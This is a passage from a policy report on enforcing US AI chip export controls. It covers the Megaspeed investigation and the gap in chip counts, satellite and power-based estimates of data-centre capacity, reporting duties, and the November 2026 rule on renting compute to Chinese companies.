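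She held the post for eight months. In October 2023 Swiftdata, a new Singaporean company that now owns all of Megaspeed, appeared in the register. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean businessman, became a director of Swiftdata on 31 October and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). By November Alice Huang was no longer a director, and her shares had gone to a company Tan owned. Thairath Online reports that Nvidia gave Megaspeed an official appointment four days after the change of owner.

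These dates look suspicious, but they also fit a lawful sale. BIS's headquarters test took effect in November 2023. Under that test, a subsidiary of 7Road would have needed a licence for advanced chips, while a company with a Singaporean parent did not. A Chinese group may lawfully sell a business for that reason, provided that it really gives up control. Even Alice Huang's personal ownership would not have settled whether a licence was needed, because the test depends on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

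Several sources suggest that she kept running Megaspeed after the filings stopped listing her as a director. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) says she was the company's chief executive in June 2025. Singapore's government described her as chief executive, chairperson and one of the company's "key controllers". Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025, almost two years after the filings changed. Culper Research, a short seller that profits when share prices fall, quoted an employee in May 2026 as saying she was "actually still our boss".

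A founder can sell a company and stay on to manage it, so this doesn't prove that Alice Huang still owned Megaspeed. Journal du Net's *Ce que l'on sait de Megaspeed et sa fondatrice Alice Huang* reports that she received one share for one Singapore dollar on the day she stepped down as managing director. One share would normally give her no control, and the filings show that she soon held no shares.

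Tan, the new owner, was hard to find. In October 2025, Cheong and Lim visited the registered address of Monster Investment, another company Tan owns, for *The Megaspeed Mystery* (2025). The address was a co-working space, and its receptionist had no record of the firm. Tan has since issued statements as Megaspeed's director.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that Li Ming, a Chinese associate of Alice Huang, had helped run the business. Singapore has charged Li with making false statements to Super Micro about the buyer and destination of servers, but the charges do not mention Megaspeed, according to Monitorul de Galati's *Megaspeed, investigată de autoritățile americane pentru posibilul transfer ilegal de cipuri Nvidia*.

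C4ADS analysed the ownership records and concluded in September 2026 that Megaspeed's ultimate beneficial owners "may have ties" to China. It identified Alice Huang as the controlling majority shareholder from March 2023, according to Știrile ProTV's *Compania Megaspeed susține că Alice Huang, aflată în centrul scandalului Nvidia*. That adds little to what the name of the British Virgin Islands company already suggested. Saying that the owners "may have ties" to China is also much weaker than showing that a company in China controlled Megaspeed after the sale to Tan.

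### Whose money paid for the chips?

Megaspeed's accounts are more informative than its list of shareholders. They show that the company financed almost all of its expansion in 2024 with money it owed to others. Its assets rose from $32.9 million at the end of 2023 to $2.98 billion a year later, while its liabilities rose from $22.9 million to nearly $3 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal*.

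Much of the money came from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its Singaporean subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, a person familiar with the deal said in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. In return, Apex took some of their assets as security, including the entire business of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The same person said that such prepayments are common between data-centre firms and their customers.

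A pledge does not make the lender an owner, so it would not count towards the percentage tests in the Affiliates Rule. But a customer that has paid in advance and holds security over the whole business can have more influence than a minority shareholder.

Reuters later reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in all. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), the total includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it is not the value of the hardware Megaspeed bought. One entry records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another records a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips.

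Both entries work out to about $3.45 million per system, a plausible price for the 72-chip Nvidia rack that Megaspeed advertises. If all 1,055 systems were such racks, they would hold about 76,000 chips. Both entries amended an agreement to supply computing power from data centres outside China. American rules largely allowed this until November 2026. The documents don't name the final users or show hardware reaching China, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*.

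### The 50,000-chip gap

Malaysian and Indonesian customs data show that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2023 to November 2025. Thairath Online puts this at around 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells. Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000, or 37% of the total, would be worth about $1.7 billion at the average import price.

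Timing could explain part of the gap. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in a six-week rush in the spring of 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator. Many buyers were then trying to get ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule. A company that buys so quickly may have nowhere to install the machines, and any chips that arrived after Nvidia's count would be missing from it. Customs data can also count a chip twice, because a server that enters Malaysia and later moves to Indonesia is an import in both countries.

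Storage becomes a less plausible explanation the longer it lasts. If the 50,000 chips were Blackwells, they would need almost 90 megawatts to run, not counting cooling, and would lose value every month in storage. Megaspeed did plan to expand. Another Malaysian company in the group, MSFusion, agreed in August 2025 to buy 52.5 acres of industrial land in Johor, but it fell behind on the payments. Warehouse receipts and power contracts would show whether Megaspeed was holding chips for sites like this.

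Megaspeed could also have resold the chips to another operator in the region. Before November 2026, such a sale generally needed no licence if the buyer had no parent company in China or another restricted country. If there was a resale, invoices and payments should confirm it.

Diversion to China would also explain the gap. Crypto News Navigator describes a Chinese company that used Megaspeed's branding, claimed to have staff in Southeast Asia and advertised jobs working on restricted Nvidia chips near a site in Shanghai. This would be a good reason to inspect the site, but a job advertisement does not show that the chips were there.

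The Information, citing two people, reported that at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips had gone to Chinese companies. CNBC could not verify this. The figure is well above the $4.6 billion in the customs data. It is also above the $4.8 billion of AI equipment that Speedmatrix bought between June 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records cited by The New York Times. The $7.5 billion figure may include purchases that those records miss or chips that Chinese companies used abroad, or it may be wrong.

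Epoch AI's assumption that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips went to China seems fair on this evidence. A dated list of serial numbers for every chip could quickly narrow the range.

### The inspection and Singapore's investigation

Singapore's police and customs service began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025, on their own initiative. The two agencies suspected false declarations in the purchase of servers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The companies had sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else.

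The Commerce Department had opened its own investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. On 24 June BIS carried out a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed with Alice Huang present. The ministry says in The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) that this was how Singapore first learned of the American interest in her. Police questioned her that day and impounded her passport.

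BIS has not published what it found. RedState, a partisan American site, reports in *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) that the visit took place in Singapore. If so, inspectors could question the management and read the paperwork, but most of the chips were in other countries.

From July 2025 Singapore repeatedly asked the United States for information to compare with the companies' accounts, but received little, according to HeadTopics' *Singapore bars Alice Huang, linked to Nvidia CEO, since February* (2026). Singapore also wanted American help in getting records from Super Micro, which had supplied servers and had given only limited cooperation.

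In February 2026 police concluded that they did not have enough evidence to establish whether Alice Huang had committed an offence in connection with the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role at Megaspeed and barred her from returning to Singapore. They had not investigated her for espionage.

This conclusion does not clear Megaspeed, although some coverage treats it as if it did. It concerned one person and offences under Singaporean law, and police reached it without the foreign records they had requested. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

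### Why Washington waited to list the company

Despite the no-sell list, Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, The New York Times reported. Nvidia says the Commerce Department gave it permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. The joint statement mentions no such permission. Chris McGuire, a technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, asked whether Nvidia's ban had covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries.

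In August 2025 Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, contacted the Commerce investigators directly after they had declined a meeting. The Justice Department later asked them to pause their work, RedState reports, citing The New York Times. The headline *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) suggests that the two events are connected. They may be, but prosecutors who take over a criminal case can have their own reasons to ask other investigators to stand back. Commerce says its agents followed procedure. House Democrats are now investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department.

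A criminal investigation did not prevent BIS from putting Megaspeed on the Entity List. On 13 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted the listing for months and that "Commerce has the pen". Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, made a similar complaint in a letter two days later, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

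Trade policy may explain the delay better than Nvidia's lobbying does. CNA reports that Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and the administration was holding back more than 100 other listings to avoid a confrontation with Beijing.

### November and December 2026

The case became a crisis for Nvidia when news organisations reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. American officials suspected that Chinese intelligence had recruited her. Nvidia said on 8 November that it was investigating whether foreign intelligence had targeted him, and he resigned on 12 November.

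The espionage allegation remains unproven. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that investigators had not decided whether she was a spy, and CNN reported that officials disagreed about the evidence. China calls the accusation groundless.

On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed, its owner Swiftdata, Alibaba's Apex and four related companies on the Entity List. Supplying them with any item subject to the EAR now requires a licence, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say in the rule that any took place. Because the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the listing covers only the companies BIS named and would not extend to a new subsidiary. Alibaba called Apex's inclusion "erroneous", said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and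 promised to pursue all legal avenues.

Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang the same day. Only days earlier, the chair had said the board did not intend to bring him back, according to Nolan (2026) in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. The independent inquiry into the intelligence question continues. Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review* reports that Nvidia also set up a board committee on export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer.

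In early December the American and Singaporean investigations were still open. The Justice Department subpoenaed Nvidia for information on Megaspeed as a potential witness, not a target, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Yeni Şafak's *US subpoenas Nvidia in alleged China chip smuggling investigations*. On 1 December Jensen Huang spent 11 hours answering questions from members of two House committees. He said he could not remember how many chips he had sold to Megaspeed, according to a summary by the Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican leadership cited in RMF24's *Nie tylko Huang. Prokuratura wzywa przedstawicieli Nvidii do złożenia zeznań*.

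### What Megaspeed and Nvidia say

Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and within all applicable export controls. On 23 December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites and reviewed its business several times without finding evidence of a violation. The ministry has also said publicly that it saw no clear evidence of one. In November 2026 Megaspeed said that media claims about it lacked "verifiable evidence" and announced an internal investigation by outside lawyers. Tan said an American law firm would review the company's processors and verify its compliance.

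Nvidia said in 2025 that its due diligence had found no diversion and that it considered Megaspeed a non-Chinese company based in Singapore, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. It now says its policy is to follow export restrictions and government lists of prohibited buyers, and that it is cooperating with the investigations. Blanche said he had no reason to call Nvidia anything but a good corporate citizen.

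Nvidia has a reasonable defence on ownership, since the register named a Singaporean owner and BIS did not list Megaspeed until November 2026. But Nvidia also had reasons to look further. Megaspeed had recently belonged to a Chinese company, had just changed hands again and had no revenue when it began planning purchases worth billions. *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, in The New York Times, quotes Aaron Bartnick, a technology-security official under President Biden, who saw "many red flags" and said the risk was hard to justify. On diversion, Nvidia can account for the 86,000 chips it catalogued in its site checks, but it has not publicly explained where the others are.

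### What each tool revealed and missed

| Tool | What it revealed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Company registers and accounts | 7Road's original ownership, the later transfers, the growth in debt and Apex's security over Speedmatrix | Who controlled Megaspeed after November 2023 |
| Customs data | About 136,000 imported chips | Where they went after arrival |
| BIS inspection | Alice Huang was still acting as chief executive | No public count of the chips |
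| Nvidia's checks | About 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites | The location of the other 50,000 |
| Singapore's investigation | The servers' route to Malaysia and Alice Huang's attempt to play down her role | Whether the servers left Malaysia |
| Press and nonprofit inquiries | The gap in the count, Alibaba's contracts and the deliveries after the no-sell listing | Proof that chips reached China |

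Better sharing of records would have helped more than better company registers. Singapore had the declarations, Malaysia had the import data, and Super Micro should have had serial numbers for the servers it sold. Investigators who could combine the three would know which machines to look for in Malaysia, and Nvidia's software might then show whether any of the newer ones were running there.

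## Can governments find data centres and measure their capacity?

The 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed could need almost 90 megawatts (MW) of power, enough for a small city. Power use on that scale is harder to hide than an invoice because it requires a large building, a grid connection and cooling equipment, and other people keep records of all three. A government can therefore look for the building as well as the chips. Large buildings are fairly easy to find, but working out from outside how many chips they hold is much harder.

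### What makes a large site visible

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images. Cooling units with fans on top sit on the roof or around the building. Rows of backup generators, usually diesel, stand beside it. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid.

Paperwork can reveal a site before building starts. American developers need building, water and air-quality permits, and many local governments put the applications online. Air-quality permits are especially useful because they list the diesel generators and their capacity, which companies often match to the site's peak demand. Some grid operators also report large new connections. Outside the United States, public permits are often harder to find.

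Company announcements are less reliable. Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its planned 100 MW data centre in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* includes an image from 3 April showing that builders had not yet finished the foundations. BIS could check satellite images in the same way when a buyer claims to have a site ready for its chips, as with the allegedly false leases in the Super Micro case. A recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, far less than one AI server.

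Ordinary images show whether a data centre has been built better than whether it is operating. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, in northern China, Epoch AI looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for coloured streaks left in images by moving fans (*Huawei Horinger*). Thermal cameras can measure heat directly. SynMax, which sells such monitoring, judged in *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* that a finished 50 MW hall at the Vineland data centre in New Jersey was not operating, although its reported start date was October 2025. Such delays are common, but a hall that stays cold long after thousands of chips arrive is worth inspecting.

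### Epoch AI's estimates and their error

Epoch AI runs the most detailed public database of large AI data centres. It began in November 2025 with 13 American sites that held about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026 it covered 96 sites and an estimated 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because Epoch has to estimate the world total from chip sales.

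For most sites, Epoch starts with the cooling equipment. It counts the units, measures their fans and estimates how much heat they can remove, using specifications for hundreds of products. It then works out the site's IT power, which is the power available to servers and network equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure given in a permit.

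Estimating a data centre's capacity from its cooling equipment works badly when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, so the method doesn't cover them.

Epoch compares its results with permits, company statements and known chip purchases. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates of total power ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch chose 147 MW.

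Epoch thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 MW, the true value would usually be between 71 and 140 MW. Epoch adjusted the cooling model to fit its reference cases, so the error may be larger for unfamiliar designs. This accuracy is good enough to compare the computing power of two countries, but not to detect that an operator has sold a tenth of its chips.

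### From power to chips

A site's power also limits how many chips it can run:

number of chips = total power ÷ total power per unit of IT power ÷ IT power per chip

Epoch assumes that data centres run by the largest cloud companies draw 1.2 watts in total for every watt their IT equipment uses, and that most others draw 1.4. At a ratio of 1.2, a 100 MW site has about 83 MW for its computers. An H100 is rated at 0.7 kW, but its share of the server's other processors, memory and fans brings this to about 1.3 kW. The site could therefore run about 64,000 H100s.

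Each of the other rows in this table changes one assumption.

| Assumption for a 100 MW site | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H100s throughout, with a ratio of 1.2 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| Another 14% of power for network and other equipment | 56,000 | 56,000 |
| A less efficient building, with a ratio of 1.4 | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| Racks only 76% full | 49,000 | 49,000 |
| Half the IT power used by ordinary servers | 32,000 | 32,000 |
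| B200s at 1.75 kilowatts each | 48,000 | 119,000 |

The 14% is Epoch's usual allowance, and the 76% is the reported rack occupancy in the Horinger area. If all four changes that lower the H100 count applied at once, the site would hold about 18,000 H100s. The same site full of B200s would have more than six times as much computing power.

Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity per megawatt at real sites also vary with the chip model. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* estimates that an Indonesian site with B200s and B300s has 84,000 H100e on 72 MW of IT power. At that ratio, 83 MW would support about 97,000 H100e. The same power would support about 70,000 H100e with the mix of Google chips in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, and about 40,000 at the ratio for Huawei's chips in Horinger.

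Electricity bills need another correction, because they record consumption rather than capacity. Epoch AI says that data centres' average power use is typically 60% to 80% of their capacity. If a site uses an average of 100 MW, its capacity may be 125 to 167 MW, enough for 80,000 to 107,000 H100s.

The Tom's Hardware article *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* calls it "virtually impossible" to get an accurate chip count from power use alone. That is right, but power use still puts a rough limit on how many chips a site can run, which can expose a large diversion. An operator that claims to be running 64,000 H100s on 10 MW is either wrong or lying. But if an operator with 64,000 H100s sent 10,000 of them to China, the remaining chips would still need 84% of the original power, and a quiet month could explain the drop.

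### What operators have to report

Governments can ask operators about a data centre's capacity instead of estimating it from outside. However, most existing and proposed reporting duties are about energy, and only Malaysia plans a general duty to report chips.

| Place | Who reports | What | To whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, in force | Owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power | Yearly energy and water use, installed power, floor area and waste heat | A European database, directly or through national authorities | Set by each member state |
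| Malaysia, planned | Data-centre operators | Imports of US-controlled graphics processors, power use, locations, operators and large cloud customers | Malaysian government | Not yet announced |
| Singapore | Not stated | The government says it tracks how chips are used and deployed | Singaporean government | Not stated |
| United States, proposed | Data centres designed for 1 MW or more | Yearly energy use and operating characteristics | Energy Information Administration | Mandatory surveys by this agency can carry daily fines |

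The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centre operators to report on their sites, and they first did so in 2024. The threshold is low enough to include a site with fewer than 400 H100s, although sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt. The EU publishes only combined figures. Operators don't have to report chip models or serial numbers, so an export official could use a site's report to check its power supply but not to find a missing server.

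The United States has no general federal requirement that data centres report their chips or energy use. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, began voluntary trials and identified 196 companies to take part, according to Rigzone's *EIA Launches Pilot Studies to Assess Data Center Energy Demand* (2026). On 27 November the agency proposed a yearly survey of about 1,400 respondents, with comments due by 26 January 2027 (Voltgrid News, *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026).

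Federal energy regulators have also approved a proposal for utilities to list customers that use 50 MW or more, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). These measures are meant to help plan the grid. BIS may be unable to use the survey answers, because American law bars agencies from enforcing other rules with data collected solely for statistics.

Malaysia's plan is more relevant to smuggling. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported graphics processors and then re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Officials with both import and power figures could look for such cases. For example, 10,000 B200s at full load would need about 21 MW including cooling, so officials could ask an operator that had imported that many but drew only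 5 MW to explain the gap.

Johari also said that operators would have to pay for power they reserve but don't use, so a company that books 100 MW and uses 50 MW would pay for all 100. The rule is mainly meant to stop companies from tying up grid capacity, but it would also make it more expensive to keep an empty hall as a cover for smuggling.

The plan is not yet law. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Of 117 approved projects, 55 were operating in November 2026, so the government would need to collect information from existing sites as well as new ones. Tom's Hardware notes that Johari did not say whether operators would have to disclose chip models and serial numbers or whether officials would inspect sites. Without serial numbers, an operator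 could divert chips and replace them with others bought elsewhere, and the totals would still match.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that Singapore's government knows "exactly how" advanced chips "are deployed within data centres in Singapore itself", according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He also offered to help American officials carry out checks, which would let them test the claim. But this tracking covers chips used in Singapore, and the servers in the Megaspeed investigation had gone on to Malaysia.

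### What an outside view leaves out

Outside observers can estimate a data centre's capacity without knowing who owns its chips. DayOne Nusajaya, in the Malaysian state of Johor, is one of the largest sites in Epoch AI's database. It has an estimated 473 MW of IT power and 584,000 H100e, almost as much computing power as Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* lists the owner of the chips as unknown.

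Epoch identifies the chips as H100s and B300s, but the cooling equipment would look much the same with other models. When Epoch has no direct information about a site's chips, it infers the model from what the owner could have bought at the time and then calculates how many the power supply could support. This method cannot be used to detect the removal of some chips, because it assumes that the site still has as many as its power supply could support.

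A data centre may also house several companies, which rent racks and share the power and cooling. Lawfare, an American national-security publication, says that this model, called colocation, accounts for more than 90% of public data centres worldwide but only about a fifth of computing capacity. An outside observer sees one set of fans for all the tenants, and even the landlord may not know who rents computing power from those tenants.

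### Could someone hide a large cluster?

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, carried out the best available test of satellite detection, using a program he built to recognise data centres in images. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the program recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. They caution that a single analysis does not establish how small a site analysts could find with more effort. The detection rate also does not measure how often the program mistakes a factory for a data centre, which matters when searching a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large sites without some idea of where to look.

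Small sites are harder to find, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. At around 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100e, a data centre needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a modest building. At 1 MW it can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container and has ordinary air-conditioning units outside. It wouldn't stand out in power records either, because millions of commercial customers use about as much electricity.

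These thresholds apply only if nobody is trying to hide a data centre. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They also try to use chip sales to estimate the maximum size of a hidden site. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This limit is too low if some traced chips have secretly changed hands, as prosecutors allege happened to many of the servers Company-1 bought.

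Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered whether a state could hide 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed. Such a cluster would need about 150 MW, which an undersea cable could supply, and the surrounding water would cool it. Thermal satellites would probably not detect it except in shallow, calm water.

Repairs would be much harder in a sealed capsule on the seabed, where technicians can't easily replace a faulty connection. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Construction would also be conspicuous, because few shipyards can build the capsules and only about 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely put a data centre underground or disguise it as a factory. This conclusion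 is untested, because nobody has publicly tried to hide a cluster that size and invited others to find it.

Other evidence could help where images fail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining infrared images and inspections with records from companies that supply specialised data-centre equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests concentrating on tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are getting better at spreading a training run across several sites, so a large project may not need one large building.

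That seems the better priority for smuggled chips. The order of 2,400 H100s reported by The Information would need less than 4 MW, including cooling. All four data centres that Clymer's program missed were smaller than 4 MW. The buyer could also split the chips between several buildings or put them in a data centre that already has a lawful purpose.

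## Can governments tell who is renting computing power?

Chinese companies that want advanced chips can rent them in someone else's data centre instead of smuggling them. Until November 2026 this was widely considered legal, so the companies had little reason to hide it. The United States now requires a licence when a data centre abroad rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. To enforce this rule, the US government has to rely on what data centres know about their customers.

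### Why renting was outside the controls

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that someone ships or transmits. In January 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's guidance, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), explained that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A company in Shanghai could therefore train a model on chips that stayed in Johor.

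BIS's October 2023 restriction on sales to third countries covered chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review points out that BIS did not say whether this included chips that a Chinese company only rented.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, and identify its beneficial owners. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not adopted the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI training requirement.

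### How much do Chinese companies rent?

Some rental contracts are public. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, have trained their latest language models on chips in Southeast Asia.

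Estimates of how much computing power China rents are rough. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that rented capacity abroad would make up about 24% of China's computing power by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk's estimates imply a higher share, about 40%, with about 1 million rented H100e out of a Chinese total of 2.5 million, or about an eighth of the world's 20 million.

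The two sources may differ more on China's total computing power than on how much it rents. The Institute for Progress expects rented capacity to reach 794.2 megawatts by the end of 2026, according to Lebanon24's *قيود أميركية جديدة على رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي*. If all of that powers computers, it could run about 610,000 H100s, or the equivalent of about 930,000 H100s with the mix of chips that Epoch AI estimated for Oracle's site in Batam. Another ChinaTalk estimate, which works backwards from demand, is too sensitive to one assumption to resolve the difference. It assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, and changing this by one percentage point changes the total by roughly 186,000 H100s.

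Both news reports say about three-quarters of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia, but the 505.8 megawatts that Lebanon24 gives for the region is 64% of the total. Both figures could be right if the region's chips are newer and supply more computing power per megawatt.

Even less is known about rentals inside the United States. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60% to China's AI computing power. The calculation is not evidence that this is happening. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in other countries, because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

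### The November 2026 rule

BIS announced its remote-access rule on 15 November 2026, three days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over the Megaspeed affair. The rule took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's new term for AI, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale takes the announcement's wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

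Under the rule, a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the seller has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to restricted companies. The restricted companies are the Chinese and other companies already covered by the headquarters test for chip sales. BIS will decide licence applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for selling the same chips to a Chinese company's own site abroad.

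National Law Review uses 15,832 TPP for an H100, so the limit works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A data centre can rent out 757 H100s to Chinese companies without exceeding the limit. With the more powerful B200, it reaches the limit at 334 chips. The computing power of INF Tech's Blackwells would be about seven times the limit, and that of Tencent's B200s 45 times. The Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai reported that Clifford Kurz, an analyst at S&P Global Ratings, equated 12 million TPP with about 1 megawatt and said most data centres would be covered.

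The limit is low, but it still allows useful work. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The same training would take about five months on 757 H100s.

The limit applies to all of a data centre's restricted customers together, so 400 H100s for each of two Chinese companies would exceed it. BIS also adds up capacity across "linked data centers", so an operator can't stay below the limit by dividing one Chinese customer's work between them. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

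The requirement can also cover customers with no Chinese owner. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that it covers a customer elsewhere that trains AI models for a restricted company or provides models to one. Read literally, this could include a European developer that rents 1,000 H100s and sells its model to a bank in Shanghai. BIS will need to clarify how broadly it intends the requirement to apply.

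A data centre may also need a licence long after it receives its chips. If it takes on enough Chinese customers to exceed the limit, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, and the owner or operator must get a licence. This applies even to an operator that played no part in importing the chips.

Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, if they want to continue. A pending application is not enough. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS would cut off their supply of new chips. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not define "significant" for this purpose or identify the legal prohibition that the licence would lift.

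The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). ByteDance could therefore keep using chips in Johor to rank TikTok videos, but could not also use them to train a chatbot.

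### What can a provider know about its customers?

Chip sellers must now ask data centres about their customer checks, which cover both who owns a customer and who controls it. Holland & Knight thinks this broadens "ultimate parent" to include companies that control a customer without owning most of it. National Law Review reports that BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Such checks should examine changes of owner like Megaspeed's in 2023.

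BIS sets no minimum percentage for these ownership checks, so a data centre may have to record a small Chinese investor in a Singaporean start-up, even though the start-up's headquarters and ultimate parent are in Singapore and its use doesn't count towards the limit. Data centres also face the same problems with company registers as chip sellers, so an honest data centre can check every document and still miss an owner who holds shares through a nominee.

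Providers do have some evidence of their own.

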